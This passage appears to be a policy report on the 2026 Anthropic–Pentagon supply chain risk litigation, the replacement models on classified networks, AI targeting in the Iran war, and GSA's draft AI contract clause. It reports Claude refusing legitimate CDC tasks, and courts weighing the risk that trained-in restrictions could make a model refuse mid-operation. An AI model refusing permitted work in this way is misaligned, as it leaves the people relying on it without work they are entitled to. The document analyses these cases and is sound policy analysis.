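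Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", MeriTalk reported. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that the judges had not endorsed Hegseth's decision. The objection was fair, since the panel had compared the harm to each side and left the legality of the designation for later.

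On June 3, the department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

### The August ruling in California

Lin gave her final decision on August 27, after a hearing in late July. She ruled for Anthropic on speech, due process and the 2010 law.

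For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that Anthropic had only refused a contract term, which was not speech. Judge Lin replied that contract negotiations can involve matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court has said about public-sector unions. Anthropic was discussing the limits on government use of frontier AI as well as the terms of one deal.

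She relied largely on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Emil Michael's memorandum recommending the designation repeatedly cited the company's public statements. She also counted the timing as evidence, because the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticized the government's position. The timing is weaker evidence than the memorandum because Amodei rejected the contract term in the same statement, so officials may have been reacting to the refusal rather than the criticism.

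The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the company's limits had been in place for two years while the department gave it a security clearance and praised its work. No document mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by accepting "all lawful uses", which makes it harder to believe that the refusal alone caused the designation.

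Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply because an ordinary customer does not forbid other companies from trading with a former supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply, because the measures went far beyond addressing a hypothetical risk of tampering. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked about ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

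**Due process.** The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Lin held that it therefore owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand, except in an emergency. She relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a company the government had labeled a "Chinese military company".

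She found no emergency. If the department was worried about a future model, it could decline to install it. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no means of doing so.

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The department had also broken the law's procedures. For example, Hegseth's letters to Congress did not include the discussion of less intrusive measures that the law requires.

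Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext, partly because they kept changing. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Lin also pointed out that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

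The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also found that five agencies, including Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services, had taken only interim steps, which Anthropic could not challenge as final sanctions.

Lin canceled the designation under the 2010 law, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the agencies' orders to remove Claude. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them and refused to delay her order by a week. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

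### The September ruling in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. It focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm, and Amodei has written that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority noted that restrictions in the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms prohibited a use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In the majority's view, this had left the department uncertain that Claude would perform as needed.

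Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought weighing such risks in a new technology was the secretary's job. Katsas and Rao had already leaned this way at the May hearing, where Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

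On due process, the majority held that the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. The 2018 law expressly allows the department to exclude a company first and hear its objections afterward when national security is urgent. The urgency in this case is debatable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove a product they had used for two years, although it also told them to do so "as soon as practical".

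On speech, the majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had put more weight on Anthropic's criticism of the department during the dispute. She was also reviewing different actions, including Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which were full of hostile language and imposed a much wider ban. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. A judge could reasonably find retaliation in the posts and be less sure about the exclusion, although Michael's memorandum was the original basis for both designations.

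Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not", because the argument as written would have supported the majority. At the hearing in May, Henderson had said that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

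### Does a supply chain risk require bad intent?

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology can endanger operations even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. The institute, which is aligned with the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its argument about operations is sound because soldiers face the same danger whether a model fails through malice or excessive caution.

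It is less clear that Congress meant to cover this danger. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. The other items on the 2018 list are sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which all involve someone interfering with a product. A model with openly declared limits seems more like an unsuitable product, which the department can decline to buy without designating anyone.

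The government replied that if it only declined to buy Claude, contractors could still build the model into software they sell to the department. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules also provide ways to control subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

### Who controls a model after deployment

Lin's ruling rests partly on how little control Anthropic has over Claude on military systems. The government did not dispute that the company cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. It also did not dispute that the department and outside cloud providers test each new model.

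The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes, but it did not claim to have found any or offer evidence that its tests would miss them. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual limit, so it gives the company no technical control.

The D.C. Circuit's concern about built-in restrictions is consistent with these findings. The restrictions are trained into the model, so Claude could refuse a task in the middle of an operation without any action by Anthropic.

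The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 and involved the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The government cited the episode repeatedly in the California case. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work and that its developer may need time to fix this. A health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a military unit may not be able to. The episode is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, the version the military used. According to an Anthropic executive's declaration, which Lin treated as undisputed, government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage limits.

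The courts also described the dispute over the military operation differently. The majority emphasized the uncertainty the dispute had caused. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. She added that Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop it.

The department could have obtained better evidence by using its tests of each new Claude model to measure how often the model refuses, then comparing the result with other suppliers' models. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether replacing Claude reduces the danger that worried the majority.

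### What is in force now

The exclusion under the 2018 law still applies to the Defense Department. Anthropic cannot supply the department directly or as a subcontractor, and contractors cannot use Claude in their defense work. They can use it in other work because Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban.

Lin's judgment stops the government from enforcing Trump's order, so civilian agencies may use Claude, though none has to buy it. In April, National Review cited reports that the administration was complying with her first injunction and letting employees and contractors use Claude. GSA, which had ended its agreement with Anthropic in February, was selling Claude again by the fall.

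Anthropic reported in October that civilian use had grown, which suggests that many agencies restored or expanded access. But there is no public list of which ones did. It is unclear, for example, whether the Treasury and the State Department, which dropped Claude within days of Trump's order, have brought it back.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, but three cases are a small sample and don't guarantee a rehearing.

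The government's Ninth Circuit appeal of the temporary injunction from March was still open in October. Such an appeal normally becomes moot once a judge issues a final judgment. The government would probably have to appeal Lin's August ruling separately to overturn it, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

A company can still refuse to let the military use its model for certain purposes, and the department can still choose another supplier. The rulings differ on what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

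Exclusion from the supply chain harms a company more than losing a contract does, because it also shuts the company out of other firms' defense work. Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Much of that estimate depended on the wider bans that Lin has since struck down, so the remaining exclusion should cost less.

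Contractors may still avoid Claude more than the law requires. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This may be simpler for a contractor than keeping Claude out of one part of its business. If many contractors do this, they will partly recreate the boycott that Hegseth had no legal power to order.

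CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association, so it has an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers. But suppliers do face uncertainty, because they cannot easily tell which contract terms the department will consider essential or how many refusals by a model would justify an exclusion. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

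The ruling could also discourage developers from being open about safety, because the majority drew on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude to follow certain values. Publishing less about training would give the government less to use against a developer, but the department would also know less about how the model might behave. A supplier that wants limits could reduce the risk by agreeing on them before deployment and letting the department test for refusals on its own tasks. This would not have helped Anthropic much, since its contracts already included its limits and the department was already testing its models.

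Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection if officials punish them for public criticism. But other judges do not have to follow a district court decision, and this one interprets only the 2010 law. In a future dispute, the department could rely on the 2018 law alone. The supplier would then have to go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September decision is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

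## 2026: replacement models on classified networks and AI in military operations

The Defense Department was already replacing Claude while the courts considered whether it could exclude the model. Claude had been the only model on the systems that the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so the military had to change models during the war.

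### The new agreements

xAI was the first replacement. On February 23, Axios reported that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude and admitted that the switch would be difficult, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. GSA's safety team had its own doubts about how readily Grok carries out harmful requests. Neither xAI nor the department appears to have published any limits on Grok's classified use.

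OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, hours after Trump's order. Tom's Hardware reported that no one had signed a formal contract at that point. OpenAI published part of the agreement's wording on February 28 and an amendment on March 2.

Google followed on April 27 by amending its existing contract, worth up to $200 million. The amendment gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, a Google spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The department may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".

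Google's limits may have weakened during the talks. An early draft would have barred the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026). The signed version reportedly says only that the technology "isn't intended for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and gives Google no veto over how the department uses it. A statement of intended use is much harder to enforce than a ban. Google has published neither text, so this comparison relies on press reports.

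Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In 2018, a similar protest led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. This time the company's leaders did not give in, according to Fortune (2026). But in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can decline to build a weapon even if its contract doesn't let it stop the department from using its general-purpose model in one.

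According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the department announced agreements on May 1 with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, a startup called Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover networks at IL6 and IL7. The IL7 label is generally used for systems above the secret level.

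| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Network | Permitted use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported February 23 | Classified systems | All lawful use | None published |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | Classified, cloud only | "All lawful purposes" | Contract clauses on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions; OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Google | April 27 | Classified, through an API | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported statement about intended use |
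| Eight companies | May 1 | IL6 and IL7 | "Lawful operational use" | None published |

In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the department had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and why it chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She set a deadline of July 20, but no reply appears to be public.

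### What OpenAI's agreement forbids

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The company does not want its technology used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than this list.

Under the weapons clause, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same as human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way. Neither clause clearly forbids anything that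 was allowed before, although breaking existing rules would now also breach the contract.

OpenAI says that the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the government could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. That would add to existing law. But in the published excerpt, the only policy with a date is the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and it appears in a sentence about testing. The clause about human control refers to law and policy in general. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later policy changes could loosen the limits, which matters because a revised directive was due in September.

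The surveillance terms improved after the first announcement. The original wording prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, so it added little to those authorities. Under the March 2 amendment, the department may not intentionally use the model for domestic surveillance, and it accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data. The government can often buy such data legally, so the agreement appears to go further than the law on this point. Amodei had given this kind of surveillance as an example of where the law has fallen behind.

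The amendment also has gaps. It covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but intelligence agencies also collect Americans' data incidentally. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department might interpret as allowing whatever those laws allow. OpenAI adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency will need a new agreement to use its services, but it describes this as something the department "affirmed" and does not quote a clause.

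### The dispute over "safety theater"

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud with its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check for forbidden uses. It can update the classifiers without asking the department. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says it will not supply models with their safeguards removed.

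In the internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". Before the leak, OpenAI had publicly answered Anthropic's public objections. It argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's", because other developers had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That description fits Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less often and whose use on classified networks Anthropic cannot see.

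Amodei's charge is most convincing for the weapons clause, and less so for the March amendment on surveillance or for safeguards that could block a forbidden request in real time. But a classifier can use only the information it is given. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations, the classifier may not be able to detect whose phones they are or how the government got the data. It also cannot detect how carefully anyone will check a ranking of targets that an officer requests.

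The restriction to cloud deployment has a similar weakness. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning on the weapon itself or close to it. This is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection. But the restriction doesn't stop a model in a distant data center from proposing hundreds of targets for people to approve quickly.

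The agreement also seems inconsistent with the department's case against Anthropic. Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, which the company had no means of doing. OpenAI could do this with its own models, if its description of the agreement is accurate, and it says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The department may have accepted this because it trusts OpenAI more or because it could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

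### Moving the work off Claude

In mid-February, a senior official said the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" if it cut ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The department instead ordered the removal of Anthropic's products first and arranged much of the replacement afterward. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

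A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In early June, though, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

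In September, Michael said that the migration was about 90% complete and that all the Maven and other Palantir work had switched "months ago", Vincent reported. If Michael and Tech Times are both right, Maven probably switched in late spring or early summer.

The migration may now be complete, though the department does not appear to have confirmed it. In a television interview on October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the replacements include models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models like Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but Maven had switched long before, and he may know less about the systems that switched last. He also has a commercial interest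 in telling customers that they can change models easily.

### How the department tested the replacements

No test results or required scores for any of the replacement models appear to be public. For Claude, the district court at least described how the department evaluates each new model, and the department may well have used the same process for the replacements.

Michael cited users' opinions as evidence that the change had gone well, saying that troops who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Speed and popularity matter in a tool used under pressure, but neither shows that the answers are correct. A fast model that is often wrong could be more dangerous than a slow one, because staff would process more of its wrong answers in a day.

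Sankar's claim of no operational impact has a similar problem. He may have meant that the software kept running. Testers could look for subtler effects by giving the old and new models the same past intelligence reports and comparing what each missed or invented. Warren asked in July how the department compares the accuracy of different developers' models on a given task, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information.

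The department's main argument for the change is stronger than its evidence about the new models. Michael thinks relying on one model was a mistake because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with an inferior tool. Using several suppliers also makes it harder for any one to dictate terms and gives the military a substitute if a model fails.

Using several models requires more testing than using one. If the department runs four models in each of ten applications, it has 40 combinations to check, and developers release new versions every few months. According to Sankar, the people who build applications on Palantir's software choose the models themselves. They can pick the best one for each job, but someone still has to notice when a change of model affects an application's results. The department can run open-weight models without the developer's help and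 examine them more thoroughly, but the developer cannot add safeguards later or see how anyone uses them.

The department also plans to put AI agents on these networks. When Google's agents became available on the unclassified portal in March, Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that "we'll get to classified and top secret" afterward.

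### The raid in Venezuela

The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid is probably the overseas operation that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about and the D.C. Circuit later cited.

Claude's role in the raid is still unclear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and cites Maduro as an example. That could involve anything from summarizing intercepted messages to working out where someone would be on a given night. Without knowing what Claude did, outsiders cannot judge whether the raid came close to either of Anthropic's limits. A raid by soldiers on a foreign leader is not mass surveillance of Americans and, on its face, is not autonomous warfare.

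### Maven and the war in Iran

Much more is known about AI in the Iran war, where the military used the Maven Smart System to help find and prioritize targets. Maven grew out of the drone-video project that Google abandoned in 2018 and Palantir took over. It now combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on a single display, and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Claude was one component of Maven, but much of the early coverage treated the two as the same thing, which Defense One (2026) warned against.

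The military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In the first 38 days, the military struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude was probably part of Maven throughout those 38 days, because they ended in early April, before Stanley expected the transition away from Claude to begin.

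Accounts differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the tool "does not explicitly create targets" but identifies points of interest for intelligence staff. Both could describe the same output, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer adds it to a list. The important difference is how much work people did before adding a suggestion to the list, and no public source gives the share of suggestions they rejected.

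Officials and Palantir say that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools help staff sift through data. Sankar rejected the idea that AI picks the targets, saying, "That's not what's happening." He called targeting a process and said that AI speeds it up. Planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, he said, and one person can now do it in four hours.

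Four hours for 1,000 strikes is an average of about 14 seconds each. Other people may have examined the targets earlier, and part of the planning is routine work such as matching aircraft to locations, so the average does not prove that anyone approved a strike after 14 seconds of thought. But at that speed the planner cannot be checking much of what the software proposes, so civilians have to be protected by reviews before or after the planning. Sankar's example does not show whether those reviews also got faster, or whether the military added staff to handle more targets.

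The only public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. Military Times reports that, in Pentagon data from that year, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures measure object recognition in images, a different task from the one Claude performed, and the system may have improved since. Even so, they are a reason to want new figures, given how widely the military now uses the system.

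### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the southeastern Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, many of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role.

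The public evidence points mainly to failures by people and older systems, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. The target, a Revolutionary Guard compound, had probably been on a list that the military built up over decades. Former military leaders said that lawyers scrutinize the list and that people would have reviewed the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note was missed and that the military's databases did not communicate with each other.

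No one has confirmed whether Maven or Claude processed the target. The military did not necessarily use the Claude-powered part of Maven for this attack, according to The New York Times, as cited in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that five months after the strike, the department had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

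AI could make this kind of error either more or less likely. A model that searched every database might have found the analyst's note and flagged the school. But a model that relies on an outdated list will pass on the list's errors faster, and reviewers with hundreds of other targets to check that day are less likely to catch them. The published evidence does not show which effect was larger in Iran.

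### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the department's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most guided missiles, attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive permits both types, but requires that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and that the department test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are certain human-supervised defensive systems, such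 as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The directive does not apply to cyber tools or unarmed vehicles.

Maven proposes targets, a person chooses among them, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. On the most natural reading, Maven is neither an autonomous nor a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's testing and approval requirements do not apply to it. They might apply if the department built the same software into a weapon, because under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank targets.

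This distinction makes sense if the person really decides. If officers approve nearly everything the software proposes, Maven differs less in practice from an autonomous weapon, but its status under the directive stays the same. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not define how much judgment is "appropriate". Warren asked the department how it decides this.

Other rules still apply to strikes that staff plan with Maven, including the law of war and the department's policy on preventing civilian harm. Until June 2026, the 2024 national security framework might also have required an impact assessment for this use of Maven.

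The 2023 directive also limits what OpenAI's contract can achieve. Like the directive, the contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That requirement probably does not apply to OpenAI's models if they help to propose targets in Maven.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has mostly asked for information. The fiscal 2024 defense policy act requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys, and it contains the statement of policy on human control over nuclear weapons. All three provisions are in force, and none prohibits a use of AI.

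An earlier bill would have gone further by banning spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A spending ban would have been easier to enforce than the statement Congress adopted, because officials may not spend money for a purpose Congress has forbidden.

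Lawmakers would not necessarily learn much about Iran from the notices or the reports. The department has to report on weapons that select targets themselves, and in its view people selected the targets in Maven. Congress would have to ask separately how often those people disagreed with the software, and the department could answer only if it had kept count.

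## 2026: contract terms and use-case checks in civilian agencies

On March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have given civilian agencies much the same right that the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026; GSAR 552.239-7001) was to go into every GSA contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and GSA planned to add it to the schedule in an update called Refresh 31. After two rounds of public comment, GSA softened or dropped many of the disputed terms, and a much narrower clause took effect on October 19.

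### What the March draft required

The seller had to let the government use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's or model developer's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. The terms therefore allowed refusals that came from training, but not filters that the developer had added to enforce its own policy.

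Schedule contracts usually include the seller's standard license agreement, as far as federal law allows, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA's draft clause would override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, including the developer's. The seller would also be responsible for the developer's compliance, even if the developer had no contract with the government. In an example from the law firm Baker Botts, a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to Veterans Affairs would be responsible for the conduct of an AI provider whose click-through terms it cannot negotiate.

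**Government data.** The government would own everything its staff entered into the system, everything the system produced, and any customized version of the model. Sellers and developers could not use this data to train or improve any AI model, or to guide their marketing and other business decisions. They would have to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. Their employees could look at it only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and they would have to log each access and let the government see the log.

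These terms protect confidential information but restrict what a developer can learn about misuse. If a government user found a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer might be able to investigate it as an incident, but could not use the conversation to train a better filter for its other customers.

Within 30 days of winning a contract, the seller had to list every AI system it was using for the work and say whether anyone had modified the system to meet foreign or commercial compliance rules. On request, it had to provide information such as system cards, known biases and limitations, and anything else the agency needed for the impact assessment that OMB requires for high-impact AI. AI agents had to summarize their intermediate steps and identify the sources they used, which would help a reviewer find where a chain of actions went wrong. The seller had 72 hours to report a security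 incident, unless FedRAMP's procedures applied.

Before withdrawing a model, the seller had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to both the old and new versions, for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. An agency could use that time to run the same tasks on both, an opportunity that FedRAMP's certificates don't provide. The seller also had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made answers less truthful. The seller did not need the agency's approval before making such a change.

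**American AI.** The draft limited sellers to AI systems "developed and produced in the United States", with no components that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Baker Botts describes a typical system as having an American model, training data labeled in Kenya, open-source code from several countries and chips manufactured in Taiwan. Read literally, the draft could have excluded nearly every frontier model.

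### How the clause would have affected a usage policy

A developer's usage policy might forbid tracking people without their consent, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did. An agency that bought the developer's model from a reseller could ask it to combine commercially purchased location records into a history of one person's movements, and the agency's lawyers might consider this legal.

Under ordinary commercial terms, the developer could block the request with a filter, warn the customer or close the account. Under the March draft, the agency could cite its license for any lawful purpose, and the clause would override the developer's usage policy. A filter that enforced the policy would put the reseller in breach of its contract, even though the developer controlled the filter. The model might still refuse because of its training, and the draft did not require the developer to change that.

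A developer's limit would therefore have had no effect if it was written in the usage policy, but might have survived if it was trained into the model. This could have encouraged developers to build more restrictions into their models. The D.C. Circuit later treated such built-in restrictions in Claude as a risk to the military.

Baker Botts argued that the clause turned the Pentagon's demand in the Anthropic dispute into a standard term for every AI vendor. The comparison is fair with respect to the license, but a company that rejected GSA's clause would have lost access to GSA's contracts, a much smaller penalty than a supply chain risk designation.

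### Objections from sellers and civil liberties groups

GSA initially gave the public two weeks to comment on the clause. On March 19, a day before the deadline, it extended the period to April 3 at industry's request, for a total of four weeks, and removed the clause from Refresh 31. Baker Botts pointed out that federal law generally requires 60 days for purchasing policies with a significant effect outside the agency, so the shorter period might have given a company grounds to challenge the clause in court.

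Sellers objected most to the ownership terms, the ban on foreign components and their liability for developers they did not control. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) said that the strict terms could keep out smaller companies. Baker Botts expected that leading AI companies might leave the GSA market if federal sales were a small part of their revenue, which would force agencies to buy from less capable suppliers. Agencies' enthusiasm for nearly free chat assistants suggests that losing the leading companies would have hurt them.

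The draft also conflicted with itself by requiring truthful answers while banning refusals based on a developer's policy. Developers write some refusals because a model is unreliable on a subject, so removing them would produce more false answers. Baker Botts also thought that the ban conflicted with the EU's AI Act, which requires safeguards for high-risk systems. That conflict may be smaller than the firm suggests, since a legally required safeguard is arguably not a "discretionary" policy.

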